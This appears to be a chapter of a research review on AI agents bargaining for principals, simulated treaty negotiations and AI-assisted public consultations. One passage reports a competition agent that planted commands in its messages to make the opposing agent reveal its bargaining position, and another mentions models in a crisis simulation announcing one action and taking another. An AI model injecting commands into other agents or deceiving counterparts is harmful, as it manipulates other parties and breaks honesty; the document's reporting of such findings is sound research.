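GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). Warm agents reached deals more often in every scenario. In the lease and job negotiations, they also earned more points and created more value. But among completed deals, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones and created no more value, so their advantage came from reaching more deals.

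Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal in 80% of its negotiations and earns 45 points from each deal, while a cold agent reaches a deal in 60% and earns 55. If they earn nothing when there is no deal, the warm agent averages 36 points per negotiation and the cold one 33. If walking away were worth 20 points, the cold agent would do better, averaging 41 points to the warm agent's 40. A state with a good alternative to an agreement therefore has less reason to want a warm agent.

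Dominant agents earned more points in completed deals but created less value. Dominance had no significant effect on how often they reached a deal. Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign these traits at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways.

Some tactics work only on AI agents. The agent that claimed the most value put commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position. When the other agent later offered worse terms than those it had revealed it would accept, the first agent replied, "how am I supposed to do that?" Its opponents rated it in the bottom 4% for satisfaction, which kept it from winning overall. The agent's author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

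The overall winner told its agent to reason step by step before bargaining. The agent worked out its goals, the value of each item, the prices it could accept and what the other side probably wanted. It had safeguards to keep these notes secret. It reached deals in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the top 1% for value created, the top 7% for value claimed and the top 3% for satisfaction. Many newer models reason before answering without being told to, so this advantage has probably shrunk. The ranking also counted satisfaction, so a principal who cared only about the terms of a single deal would have preferred the agent that extracted secrets.

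### Bargaining over a price with hidden limits

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the setting in which Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that some worthwhile deals must fail. Five language models bargained over 600 items, each playing both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Each side had a private price limit, and 400 of the items had a price that both sides could accept. The agents had up to ten rounds and made binding offers separately from ordinary messages, so software could record exactly what they had agreed. The table covers only the 400 items for which a deal was possible.

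| Model | Share of the gain as buyer | Share of the gain as seller | Deals reached as buyer | Deals reached as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 77% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% | 97% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 50% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 58% | 94% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% | 86% | 95% |

Sellers had an advantage because they named the first price. OpenAI's o3 used this advantage most aggressively. It opened at about three times its own limit, compared with about twice for the others, and then conceded faster than they did to close the deal. The competition suggested that a friendly tone may help an agent reach agreement, but conceding quickly did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash. It conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it reached the fewest deals and got the smallest share.

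Over all pairings, the agents reached about 94% of the worthwhile deals. This set-up was much easier than the earlier example of Birch and the government, where even the best mechanism completed only 56% of the worthwhile deals and captured 84% of the possible gain. For an item advertised on Craigslist at $100, the seller's limit was equally likely to be anywhere from $30 to $45, and the buyer's anywhere from $20 to $105. The best possible mechanism must do at least as well here as a fixed price of $45, which every seller and most buyers would accept. That price would complete 89% of the worthwhile deals and capture 98% of the possible gain, because the deals it missed would all offer small gains.

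Bergemann and colleagues do not report what share of the possible gain the agents captured, but if the failed deals were of average size, the agents lost about 6% of the possible gain, more than the fixed price would have lost. The loss may be smaller, since Gemini 2.5 Flash failed less often when it valued the item highly. The comparison with the fixed price is rough, because the $45 calculation applies only to the Craigslist items, about 60% of the catalogue, and requires knowing how the researchers chose the limits. Still, a fixed price would have done about as well as the agents, and their bargaining mainly decided who got the gain.

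The researchers also trained two small open models, versions of Qwen3, to bargain. Learning to imitate transcripts of a stronger model negotiating with itself roughly doubled the models' share of the gain, but they reached fewer deals. The models then practised against GPT-4.1, with rewards based on the results. They reached more deals again, but their share fell part of the way back. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which did not distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal. Designers who reward a delegate for reaching agreements could make the same mistake and leave a government with an agent that rarely refuses an offer.

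### Structured talks and specialised software

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested whether stricter rules for the conversation help. Two agents divided two goods, with 100 units of each. One agent valued the first good at 2 points a unit and the second at 1, and the other agent had the opposite values. If each took all of the good it preferred, together they would earn 400 points, the maximum. Splitting both goods equally would earn them 300, or 75% of the maximum.

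In free conversation, agents running on two Llama models earned 75% and 76% of the maximum when they reached a deal, hardly better than an equal split. With a fixed format for offers and acceptances, they earned 76% and 84%. When a program also checked every message against the rules, they earned 78% and 83%, and the results varied less. The format also raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 90% and 93% to 100% for both models. However, the researchers read the first model's three failed conversations and found that two had ended in agreements their software missed. Each condition had only 30 trials, and the clearest improvement is the second model's rise from 76% to 84%.

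Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Honest bidding is the best strategy, as under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule. One model bid its exact value of 90 in all 30 trials, while the other did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. Both won every time, so the inaccurate bids did no harm, but a model that bid 100 against a rival's 95 would have paid more than the item was worth. A designer therefore cannot assume that agents will report honestly just because a mechanism is incentive compatible. In a third task, three agents had six rounds to agree on exactly how to divide five jobs, and they succeeded in only one of 24 attempts. The researchers suspect that the task was too hard for such a small model and acknowledge flaws in its setup.

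Programs other than language models can also negotiate. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers bargain over prices. Nine programs using hand-written rules, search, optimisation or machine learning played both roles. Each shipper negotiated with every carrier at once, and a matching procedure then decided which agreed deals went ahead, so an agent could agree a price and still lose the business to a rival.

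The researchers then tested each of nine language models against three of these programs. Against the two strongest, an optimiser and a program trained by imitation, the language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. Against a simple rule-based program, they lost ten comparisons and won four. In two of those wins, the language model often got no business and so earned nothing, while the rule-based program lost money. The best language model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, earned more as a shipper than all three programs, but not significantly more. A DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size hardly ever completed a deal because it ran out of time on the researchers' computer. All nine models were small enough to run on a single workstation, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

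The specialised programs also had serious weaknesses. One was trained only in isolated negotiations. As a carrier, it won business 62% of the time in a balanced market but only 16% when there were fewer shippers to compete for. Another was trained against rivals, but one of its inputs worked differently in the tournament than in training. In one negotiation the researchers examined, it opened as a shipper by offering about 94% of the most it could pay, and the carrier accepted immediately. A ministry that tested its delegate against a single opponent could easily miss such faults.

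### Barter among many agents

Krier's case for bargaining at scale depends on agents being able to make deals among thousands of people. Imas and Krishnan tested bargaining on a much smaller scale, without money. Each agent started with one good and wanted another, and could take one action per round. Two agents that want each other's goods can swap. In a larger group, the owner of the good an agent wants usually wants something else, so the agents have to arrange chains of trades. If wants are random, the chance that a swap suits both sides is one in three with four agents and one in eleven with twelve.

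The language models managed this in very small groups, but with 8 to 12 agents fewer than half of the trades succeeded. A central planner improved the results only slightly. The researchers then let agents issue IOUs, expecting that these might become money, but they did not. When the researchers added an exchange where agents could buy and sell for money, every agent got what it wanted. With eight agents, the exchange received 23 messages and sent 23.

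The experiment does not refute Krier, because the agents he describes pay one another in money. It also does not test the problem of hidden information, since its agents only had to get the good they wanted, not agree on what it was worth. The result is more discouraging for an AI treaty with many members, because states would be trading chip exports, inspection rights and security guarantees. These have no common price, so the states' agents would face something closer to barter. Tradable permits for training runs could do part of what money did in the experiment, but the states would first have to agree to create them.

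### Following the principal's wishes or interests

An AI agent that bargains skilfully still needs to know what to bargain for. It could do what its principal would choose, or what it thinks is best for the principal. Political theorists call a representative who does the first a delegate and one who does the second a trustee. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using profiles of 100 fictional American voters. In one condition, a language model predicted how each person would vote on a policy. In the other, it estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that person in the short and the long term, and a formula combined the estimates into a vote.

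Suppose the model gives "yes" a score of 30 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and gives "no" 60 and 50. If the long term gets more than half the weight, the trustee votes "yes", even if the voter would have voted "no". The voter supplies none of these numbers, so the result depends heavily on the model's estimates of what is good for people.

On policies that divide experts, the trustee's votes moved towards the model's own opinions. With GPT-4o, the share of votes matching the model's own choice rose from 63% to 83%, and the other three models showed the same pattern. Across the four models, average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The shift differed greatly between groups. Votes cast for Republican profiles matched the models' opinions 19% of the time when the models predicted how the person would vote, and 62% when they judged the person's long-term interests.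 For Democratic profiles, the figure fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. Votes for low-income profiles also shifted much more than those for high-income ones.

Fulay and colleagues found support for using trustees, whose votes were usually closer to expert opinion on five subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccines and climate change. Average support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But on all five subjects the models' own opinions already matched the experts', so the experiment does not show whether a trustee follows the evidence or just its own opinions. The voters were also fictional, so nobody could say whether the trustee had served them well. If citizens used such agents to vote on AI policy, the models' developers would gain influence, much as they could by setting an AI representative's default position.

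Loyalty also leaves open whether an agent should vote honestly, because a principal might want a delegate that misreports its preferences when doing so would produce a better result. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, designed a test with 600 small elections under five voting rules. The model sees its assigned preferences and the other four ballots. A program tries every vote the model could cast, and in exactly half of the elections a dishonest vote would give the model a better result. The model votes under instructions to be honest, to get the best result, to remember the civic importance of honesty, or to act as an expert on voting.

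The design can distinguish a model that refuses to lie from one that tries to but miscalculates. The paper gives results only for simple baselines, not language models. An agent that voted at random would find a profitable lie 22% of the time when one existed, and would cast a dishonest ballot 93% of the time when none existed.

### When one side has the better agent

In Bergemann and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 12% of the gain as a buyer against o3 as the seller, while another copy of o3 got 32%. Alder and Birch would both accept a pause of two to eight months. If a difference that large carried over to their negotiation, the firm with the weaker agent could do worse by about 1.2 months.

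The weaker agent may also accept a deal that its principal should refuse. For 200 items, no price suited both sides. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 still sold 11.5% of these items below its own limit, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sold 9.5%. Their instructions had forbidden this and told them to calculate the result before accepting. As sellers facing o3, the stronger models rarely or never made this mistake. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to pressure. A few lines of ordinary code could also block every offer below a fixed price, but code could not so easily detect a treaty clause that gave inspectors more access than a ministry could accept.

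Krier expects the advantage of a better agent to level off. The small gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fits this view, but the other three models were well behind, at least as buyers. Price alone did not explain the differences. OpenAI charged the same per token for o3 and GPT-4.1, although o3 used more tokens because of its long reasoning. A small firm or state might therefore afford a good agent, but it would also need to know which agents are good and be allowed to use them. A government without access to the best foreign models could be at a lasting disadvantage.

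Small states already negotiate against larger and better-staffed delegations, so even a mediocre agent might help them. These experiments cannot show whether it would, because they compare agents with one another and not with the officials a small state would otherwise send. A small state would also have fewer experts to notice if its agent conceded too much.

The choice of procedure can matter as much as the choice of agent. In open bargaining, o3 used its skill to win a larger share of the gain. A fixed price would have left it nothing to bargain over, and in Albayaydh and Zhao's auction the less accurate bidder won as often as the accurate one. Small states and firms therefore have the most to gain from simple rules that reward honesty. The stronger party gives up an advantage by accepting such rules, so the weaker ones would have to press for them before bargaining over the terms begins.

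## Simulated negotiations between states

In the bargaining experiments, each agent acted for a principal, but researchers also have language models play the governments themselves. A ministry could use such a simulation to rehearse a negotiation, or run the same talks hundreds of times to find packages of terms that every simulated party accepts. Treaty drafters could test a rule before adopting it by watching how simulated members exploit it. Exercises with human players need expert facilitators and trained professionals who take part repeatedly (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs as Strategic Actors*), so governments can't hold them often.

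Some of these uses need more realism than others. If two simulated governments accept a package of terms nobody had thought of, real officials can judge it for themselves, even if the simulation was crude. But a prediction that Beijing would accept the package is useful only if the model playing Beijing makes roughly the decisions Beijing would.

### Whether simulated players respond to incentives

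To test a treaty rule, a researcher changes the incentives and sees whether the players behave differently. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) examines whether language models respond to incentives at all when assigned a character. Its game has an industrialist who can pollute, a government that can regulate, an activist who can campaign and a citizen who can buy green products. These are interest groups rather than states, but a model told to play a foreign ministry could also fail to respond to incentives.

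The researchers wrote 53 scenarios. In 41, the environmentally friendly choices formed an equilibrium. In the other 12, the equilibrium was for the industrialist to pollute and nobody to resist. Four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters played each scenario with and without a description of their character's motives, and with and without a full table of payoffs.

In the 12 scenarios where polluting gave higher payoffs, models with a character description almost never reached the equilibrium, even when they could see the payoffs. Removing the descriptions alone made no difference. When the researchers also showed the payoffs, the larger of two Qwen models reached the equilibrium in 90% of runs and the smaller one in 65%, while the Llama and Mistral models never reached it. Even the larger Qwen model didn't respond to incentives reliably. In the 41 environmentally friendly scenarios,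 its success rate without a character description fell from 96% with the payoffs hidden to 17% with them shown.

Small changes to the characters' descriptions also affected the outcomes. Seven versions of the same characters produced more than two different outcomes per scenario on average, although the incentives stayed the same. A simulated ministry described as "committed to AI safety" might keep every agreement, including one that rewarded cheating.

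Models without an assigned personality can also miss a change in incentives. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had models play a regulator, an AI developer and a user. If the user adopts the developer's system, the developer and the regulator each earn 4. Making the system safe costs the developer 0.5, and a strict regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5. The developer therefore earns 3.5 by complying under either kind of regulator, while cheating earns it 2.5 under a strict regulator and 4 under a lenient one.

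Being strict reduces the regulator's payoff by 0.5 in one version and by 5 in another. If users adopt AI regardless, a regulator facing a safe developer only loses by being strict. One remedy is for users to adopt AI only when the regulator has a reputation for strictness. A lenient regulator then gets nothing, while a strict one facing a safe developer gets 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 in the first version and 4 − 5 = −1 in the second. The remedy should therefore work when strictness reduces the payoff by a small amount and fail when the reduction is large.

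In single-round games with this rule, agents running on GPT-4o tended to trust and comply whether enforcement was cheap or expensive. Agents running on Mistral Large tended towards distrust, unsafe development and lenient regulation in both cases. Each model's behaviour therefore matched the theory at only one of the two enforcement costs. A government might adopt the rule where it would fail if it tested only with GPT-4o, or reject it where it would work if it tested only with Mistral Large.

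### Non-binding promises and deals that take effect

Governments often make non-binding declarations. In Gan's model of an unmonitored pause, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to pause changes nothing if the countries decide only once. Promises are more likely to matter when the game is repeated. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small language models play the prisoner's dilemma and three other games for ten rounds. In half of the pairs, each player sent a one-sentence, non-binding message before every move.

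Players changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and less steady in five. In the 16 combinations where the instructions presented the game as international relations, messages made play steadier in 13 and less steady in none. Messages also made it more common for both players to choose the action that benefited them jointly.

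Much of the average reduction in switching comes from two models, Qwen and Granite. Without messages, they changed their action more than 90% of the time, even in a game where one action is always better whatever the partner does. Governments don't reverse their policies every round for no reason. The other two models, Gemma and Falcon, were much steadier without messages, and messages reduced their switching by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points. Lorè and colleagues also replaced the partner's message with unrelated text in individual decisions. For Falcon, the unrelated text had about the same immediate steadying effect as the real message. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a joint declaration on AI would make governments more consistent.

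A binding deal can also fall short because the parties can't deliver what they promised. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries that negotiate tariffs and shares of trade. Software rejects terms that break the simulation's rules, carries out the rest and calculates the effect on each country's economy. Suppose an exporter can supply 100 units but has promised 80 to one country and 60 to another. If both have equal priority, they receive about 57 and 43 units. An AI treaty could fall short in the same way if members promised more inspections than the available inspectors could carry out.

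Agents that received only instructions accepted 75% of proposals and scored 57.1 out of 100 on an index of economic health. A more elaborate agent, which remembered how earlier deals had turned out, accepted 85% and scored 68.8. Kong and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate is a poor guide to the value of the deals. Their results only partly support this, since the five types of agent they compared rank in the same order on both measures. But the differences in agreement rate don't reflect how much better some agents did. The elaborate agent's rate was only five points above the next best agent's, but it met 71% of its trade targets compared with 55%. The researchers describe the simulation as a test of agents, not a forecast of trade policy.

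### How simulated players compare with people

Solopova and colleagues compared six commercial models with students on American graduate courses who had played governments and other organisations in four exercises about the Arctic, the Middle East, tensions over Taiwan and an American wildfire. In each round, a group of students chose one economic, one security and one political action for its side from menus of three to six options. The models received the same briefings and menus.

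In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25% (Grok) to 54% (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to 16% to 33%. Picking at random from three to six options would match the students' choice 17% to 33% of the time, so the second-round results are hard to distinguish from guessing.

The design may explain part of the fall. The students learned the results of the first round before making their second choices, but under the published prompt, one model had to choose for every government and for both rounds at once, so it could not react to anything and was not really negotiating. The wildfire exercise, in which the models agreed with the students most, had only one round. Since one group of students usually played each side, nobody knows how often a second group would have agreed with the first.

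When the models explained their choices, they mostly wrote about stability, cooperation and reducing risk, and seldom about gaining an advantage over a rival. Solopova and colleagues suspect that this limits how well the models can represent hostile or power-seeking governments. But they also describe a nuclear-crisis simulation, published by Kenneth Payne in 2026, in which models playing opposing leaders announced one course of action and took another.

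The best evidence on whether simulated groups behave like real ones comes from Shao (2026), *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, in which models replayed the discussions of 100 online groups that had tried to solve a logic puzzle. In a typical version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and players must work out that they need to turn over only A and 7 to check whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

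Language models can solve this puzzle much better than most people, so Shao gave each agent the answer that a real participant had chosen before the discussion. The agents then discussed the puzzle and could speak or pass in each round. They ran on a DeepSeek model in two modes, ordinary chat and one that reasons before answering. The table shows how often everyone in a group ended with the same answer.

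| Comparison | Human groups | Chat mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 groups | 24% | 86% | 96% |
| The 45 groups in which every person spoke | 51% | 85% | 96% |
| The 98 groups with at least two submitted answers | 52% | 86% | 96% |
| Agents cannot stop early | – | 87% | 100% |
| Words replace the letters and numbers | – | 80% | 99% |
| Agents cannot stop early or see each other's messages | – | 31% | 91% |

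The first row exaggerates the difference. About a fifth of the human participants never wrote anything, and the original data counted their last recorded selection as their final answer, so one silent person could prevent a consensus. The agents almost always spoke, and the software required a final answer from each. Shao therefore looked separately at groups in which everyone had spoken, and at the answers people had submitted. In both comparisons, the gap is still about 34 percentage points for the chat mode and 44 for the reasoning mode. Shao chose these comparisons after seeing the results, but the planned comparison, in the first row, shows an even larger gap.

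The other controls rule out simpler explanations. The simulation normally ended once the agents agreed, which might have made a temporary consensus final, but making every group continue to the last round hardly changed the result. The models might also have remembered the answer to a famous puzzle, so Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern". The reasoning agents still nearly always agreed, but 74% of the groups now agreed on a wrong answer. A different model, Qwen3-14B, reached consensus in 66% of all groups, compared with 24% for the people.

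When the agents could not see one another's messages, most of the chat mode's consensus disappeared, so it had come from the discussion. The reasoning agents still agreed 91% of the time, because they had solved the familiar puzzle separately and reached the same answer. Agreement between several copies of a model may therefore only mean that the copies produce similar reasoning.

The agents also gave up their assigned positions easily. Only 35% of those in chat mode and 17% of those in reasoning mode kept their starting answer throughout. Changing a wrong answer is sensible in a puzzle, but a simulated delegation that abandoned its instructions as easily would make a deal look far more likely than it was. Telling chat agents to stay in their roles lowered consensus from 99% to 82%, but reminding them of their original answer at every turn did not lower it further.

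The 34- and 44-point gaps came from a logic puzzle, which has a correct answer and no conflict of interest, so they can't be carried over to treaty talks. The error might even run in the opposite direction. When Shao used the same method on a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, the agents changed their opinions less readily than the students did. That comparison involved only 20 people in five groups, so it proves little. But if the direction of the error depends on the subject, a ministry cannot correct a simulation by subtracting a fixed amount from its agreement rate.

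### Which foreign-policy tasks researchers have tested

Few studies test AI on tasks close to diplomacy. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 records, mostly titles and abstracts, published between 2018 and April 2026, and found only 12 relevant papers. Five deal directly with the conduct of foreign policy. They examine escalation in military and diplomatic decisions, differences between models and human experts in a wargame, the safety of military decision aids, bias over disputed territory, and how models weigh interests against ethics. The other seven use strategy games such as Diplomacy and Civilization as substitutes.

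The true number of direct studies is probably somewhat higher than five. That count omits Solopova and colleagues' work, for example, and governments may have run secret tests. But the existing research has large gaps. Pozniak and Sania note that simulations rarely consider whether an agreement lasts, and that evaluations rarely measure how well a system builds trust or handles emotions and cultural differences. Tests with a single score also leave out the conflicting goals of real governments, which want security, economic gain and political survival at home. An AI treaty would depend on all of these. A test that ends when the parties sign cannot show whether a legislature would ratify the text or whether the next government would comply with it.

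Pozniak and Sania propose testing models on smaller tasks, such as mapping each party's interests and constraints, spotting signs of escalation, generating policy options, finding ambiguous clauses in a draft and tracking compliance. They have not yet run these tests. They also plan to compare officials working alone, models working alone and the two working together, to see whether a ministry gains anything from using the system.

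### Uses that survive these problems

Simulated negotiations are still useful for finding options because people can check the results. A ministry could run simulated talks with several models and many descriptions of each government, then give its negotiators the most promising packages of terms. Overly agreeable agents would suggest some terms that no real government would accept, but the negotiators could discard those. The more serious risk is that all the models overlook the same option, so the ministry should not assume the simulations have found every option.

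Stress-testing a treaty text works for a similar reason. If a simulated member finds that a six-month notice period gives it time to overtake a rival before the others can vote, lawyers can confirm the loophole by reading the clause, whether or not a real government would have behaved like the model. Researchers should tell some agents to exploit the text and give them explicit payoffs, since models playing a responsible government may never try to cheat. A test that finds no loophole provides little reassurance, because the models may have overlooked an incentive that a real government would notice.

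Rehearsal is a more doubtful use of these simulations. Officials can practise explaining a proposal and answering objections, and a later section describes simulators built for this purpose. But if they practise against models that concede too easily, they may enter the real negotiation expecting concessions that the other side does not intend to make.

None of these studies supports using a simulation to predict what a government will accept. Suppose 90 of 100 simulated negotiations end with China accepting a 12-month pause. The figure could reflect China's interests, but it could equally reflect the choice of model, a sentence in the description of the ministry or the agents' tendency to agree. Running another thousand simulations would make the figure more precise without removing any of these sources of error. To test whether such figures predict what governments do, researchers would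 have to record them before real talks and compare them with the outcomes.

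## AI tools used in public consultations and in diplomacy

Companies, governments and the United Nations have already used AI tools with real citizens and diplomats. Most of these tools gather opinions or help people prepare, and officials or company staff decide what to do with the results.

### How Polis finds agreement

Polis is a free consultation website that predates today's chatbots. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They can't reply to statements, which leaves less room for quarrels. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Polis with the Habermas Machine because Polis produces a map of disagreement instead of a single agreed text.

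The software records each person's votes as a row of numbers, with 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass, and fills in missing votes with the average vote on that statement. It then finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most and uses them to place everyone on a flat map, where people who voted alike are close together. A clustering procedure divides the people on the map into a few groups. The software uses only the votes, not the wording of the statements or the participants' age or party.

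Polis finds statements with support across groups by estimating the chance that a member of each group would agree, then multiplying the estimates. If n members of a group voted on a statement and a of them agreed, the estimate is (a + 1)/(n + 2). The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate near one half when few members have voted.

Suppose 100 people vote on AI policy and fall into groups of 80 and 20. In the large group, 76 people support a pause in training and 56 support publishing all safety tests. In the small group, two support the pause and 14 support publication. The pause scores 77/82 × 3/22 = 0.13 and publication scores 57/82 × 15/22 = 0.47, so Polis ranks publication higher even though 78 people support the pause and only 70 support publication.

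The small group can therefore block a popular statement, much as either group of countries can block a decision under the Montreal Protocol's double majority. Fish and colleagues' algorithm would instead give every large enough group a statement of its own. Many Polis consultations are open to anyone, so an organised campaign whose members all vote the same way might appear on the map as a separate group and gain the power to block statements.

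Taiwan's government used Polis in 2015 to consult the public about Uber, and its later rules for the company followed several of the statements that participants widely supported. The votes were not binding, and without a comparison it is hard to say how different the rules would have been after an ordinary consultation.

### The publicly sourced constitution

Anthropic has trained its Claude models partly with a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. The company wrote the first one itself, and in 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to let the public write another. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the wider population, used Polis to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of fewer than 40 each, so a typical participant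 voted on a small fraction of the statements.

Polis found two groups of participants, who agreed on most statements but disagreed about whether an AI system should put the common good ahead of individual rights. The researchers left out statements that divided the groups, removed duplicates, combined similar ideas and rewrote the rest in the form that training required. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. The public version put more emphasis than Anthropic's on impartial information and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

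Anthropic then trained two models by the same method, one on each constitution. They did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in a standard test. This comparison is good evidence about how the text affects a model. The consultation itself had no comparison group, so a second sample of Americans or an ordinary opinion poll might have produced different principles.

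The result did not bind Anthropic, which used the public constitution for research. In March 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026, it published a much longer constitution written by its own staff, with comments from outside experts. The Collective Intelligence Project has continued its work separately. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* lists open-source systems for aligning models with constitutions among the tools the Project is developing.

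### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. In August 2025, the company compared the document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants had to read English but could give their reasons in their own language.

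Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI had written three of the answers to cover a range of opinions, and its GPT-4o had produced the fourth. Participants also explained their rankings and wrote criteria for a good answer, all without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, which it called the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same answers according to the document.

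People agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is less informative than it looks. Two members of the public would not always agree with each other, and random guessing would have scored 50% if OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers. The ranker's training also included earlier data on human preferences, which OpenAI thinks probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of its agreement with the participants may therefore have come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec.

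OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and kept the changes that made the ranker agree more closely with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed, for example, that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher could not read all the responses from a much larger public.

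OpenAI's staff made the final decisions in internal reviews. They adopted some proposals, deferred others and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. Proposals that only clarified the existing text were easier to accept than those that changed a principle, and the rules that users and developers cannot override were the hardest to change. Reviewers worried that more permissive rules could allow large-scale political manipulation, a risk that participants had no reason to consider because they judged one answer at a time. Participants had also judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot.

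These objections are sensible, but they also show how little authority the participants had. OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and could reject the conclusions. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of the study, and accepts that a largely automated process may not give the public enough reason to consider the results legitimate.

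The arrangement looked much the same in March 2026. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how any employee can propose changes, which a broad group of staff across departments approves. The company writes that public feedback has led to many changes since the first version in 2024 and that it is investing in collective alignment. It doesn't report a second round or give the public a vote.

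### Habermolt

Participants in all these consultations had to read and vote for themselves. Habermolt, a public website that Low and colleagues built, gives each user an AI delegate that can take part while the user is away. When they wrote about it in May 2026, it had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. One of its creators, Michiel Bakker, also worked on the Habermas Machine.

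The agent first interviews its user and stores what it learns in a written profile. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges the profile informative enough. It writes a short opinion for the user, may propose a group statement, and ranks all the statements so far. The Schulze method then determines the winning statement. There is no final round, and any new ranking can change the result.

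When someone adds a statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking, where it stays until the other agents next review their rankings. A user's ranking can therefore include a statement that neither the user nor their agent has read. Users can edit anything their agent has done, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them.

The agents tended to write similar opinions. Low and colleagues measured the similarity in meaning between opinions within a deliberation, on a scale where 1 means identical. Opinions that agents wrote from stored profiles averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were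 just as similar (0.747). Longer profiles didn't reduce the similarity either.

People who complete an interview about a topic may have more distinctive views on it, and only 33 of the 906 opinions analysed came from such interviews. But the identical openings are hard to explain unless the language model supplied much of the content. The agents seem to have fallen back on a default, as in Chen, Huang and Luo's theoretical model. If thousands of citizens sent such agents to a consultation, officials could mistake that default for public agreement.

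Low and colleagues also compared the winning statements from ten deliberations with statements produced by nine other methods. Two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, judged whether each statement represented each user better than an ordinary AI summary of everyone's opinions. They also scored from 1 to 5 how easily an official could turn each statement into policy. The table shows four of the methods, with the OpenAI model's judgement first.

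| Method | Preferred to the ordinary summary | Usefulness for policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements (Habermolt) | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model writes an ordinary summary | 50% / 50% (by definition) | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model writes a summary and is told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One model writes 15 statements and agents rank them | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |

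Low and colleagues conclude that it is hard for a statement to both represent people and be specific enough to act on. A score of 2 corresponds to a sentence such as "AI systems should be transparent and accountable", which does not say who must act. The OpenAI model's judgements strongly support their conclusion, but the Anthropic model's hardly do, because it found the specific summary almost as representative as Habermolt's statement. There were only ten deliberations and no ratings from users, so it is too early to say which model was right. Habermolt's agents had also worked on their statements for weeks, whereas the other systems wrote theirs in a single round.

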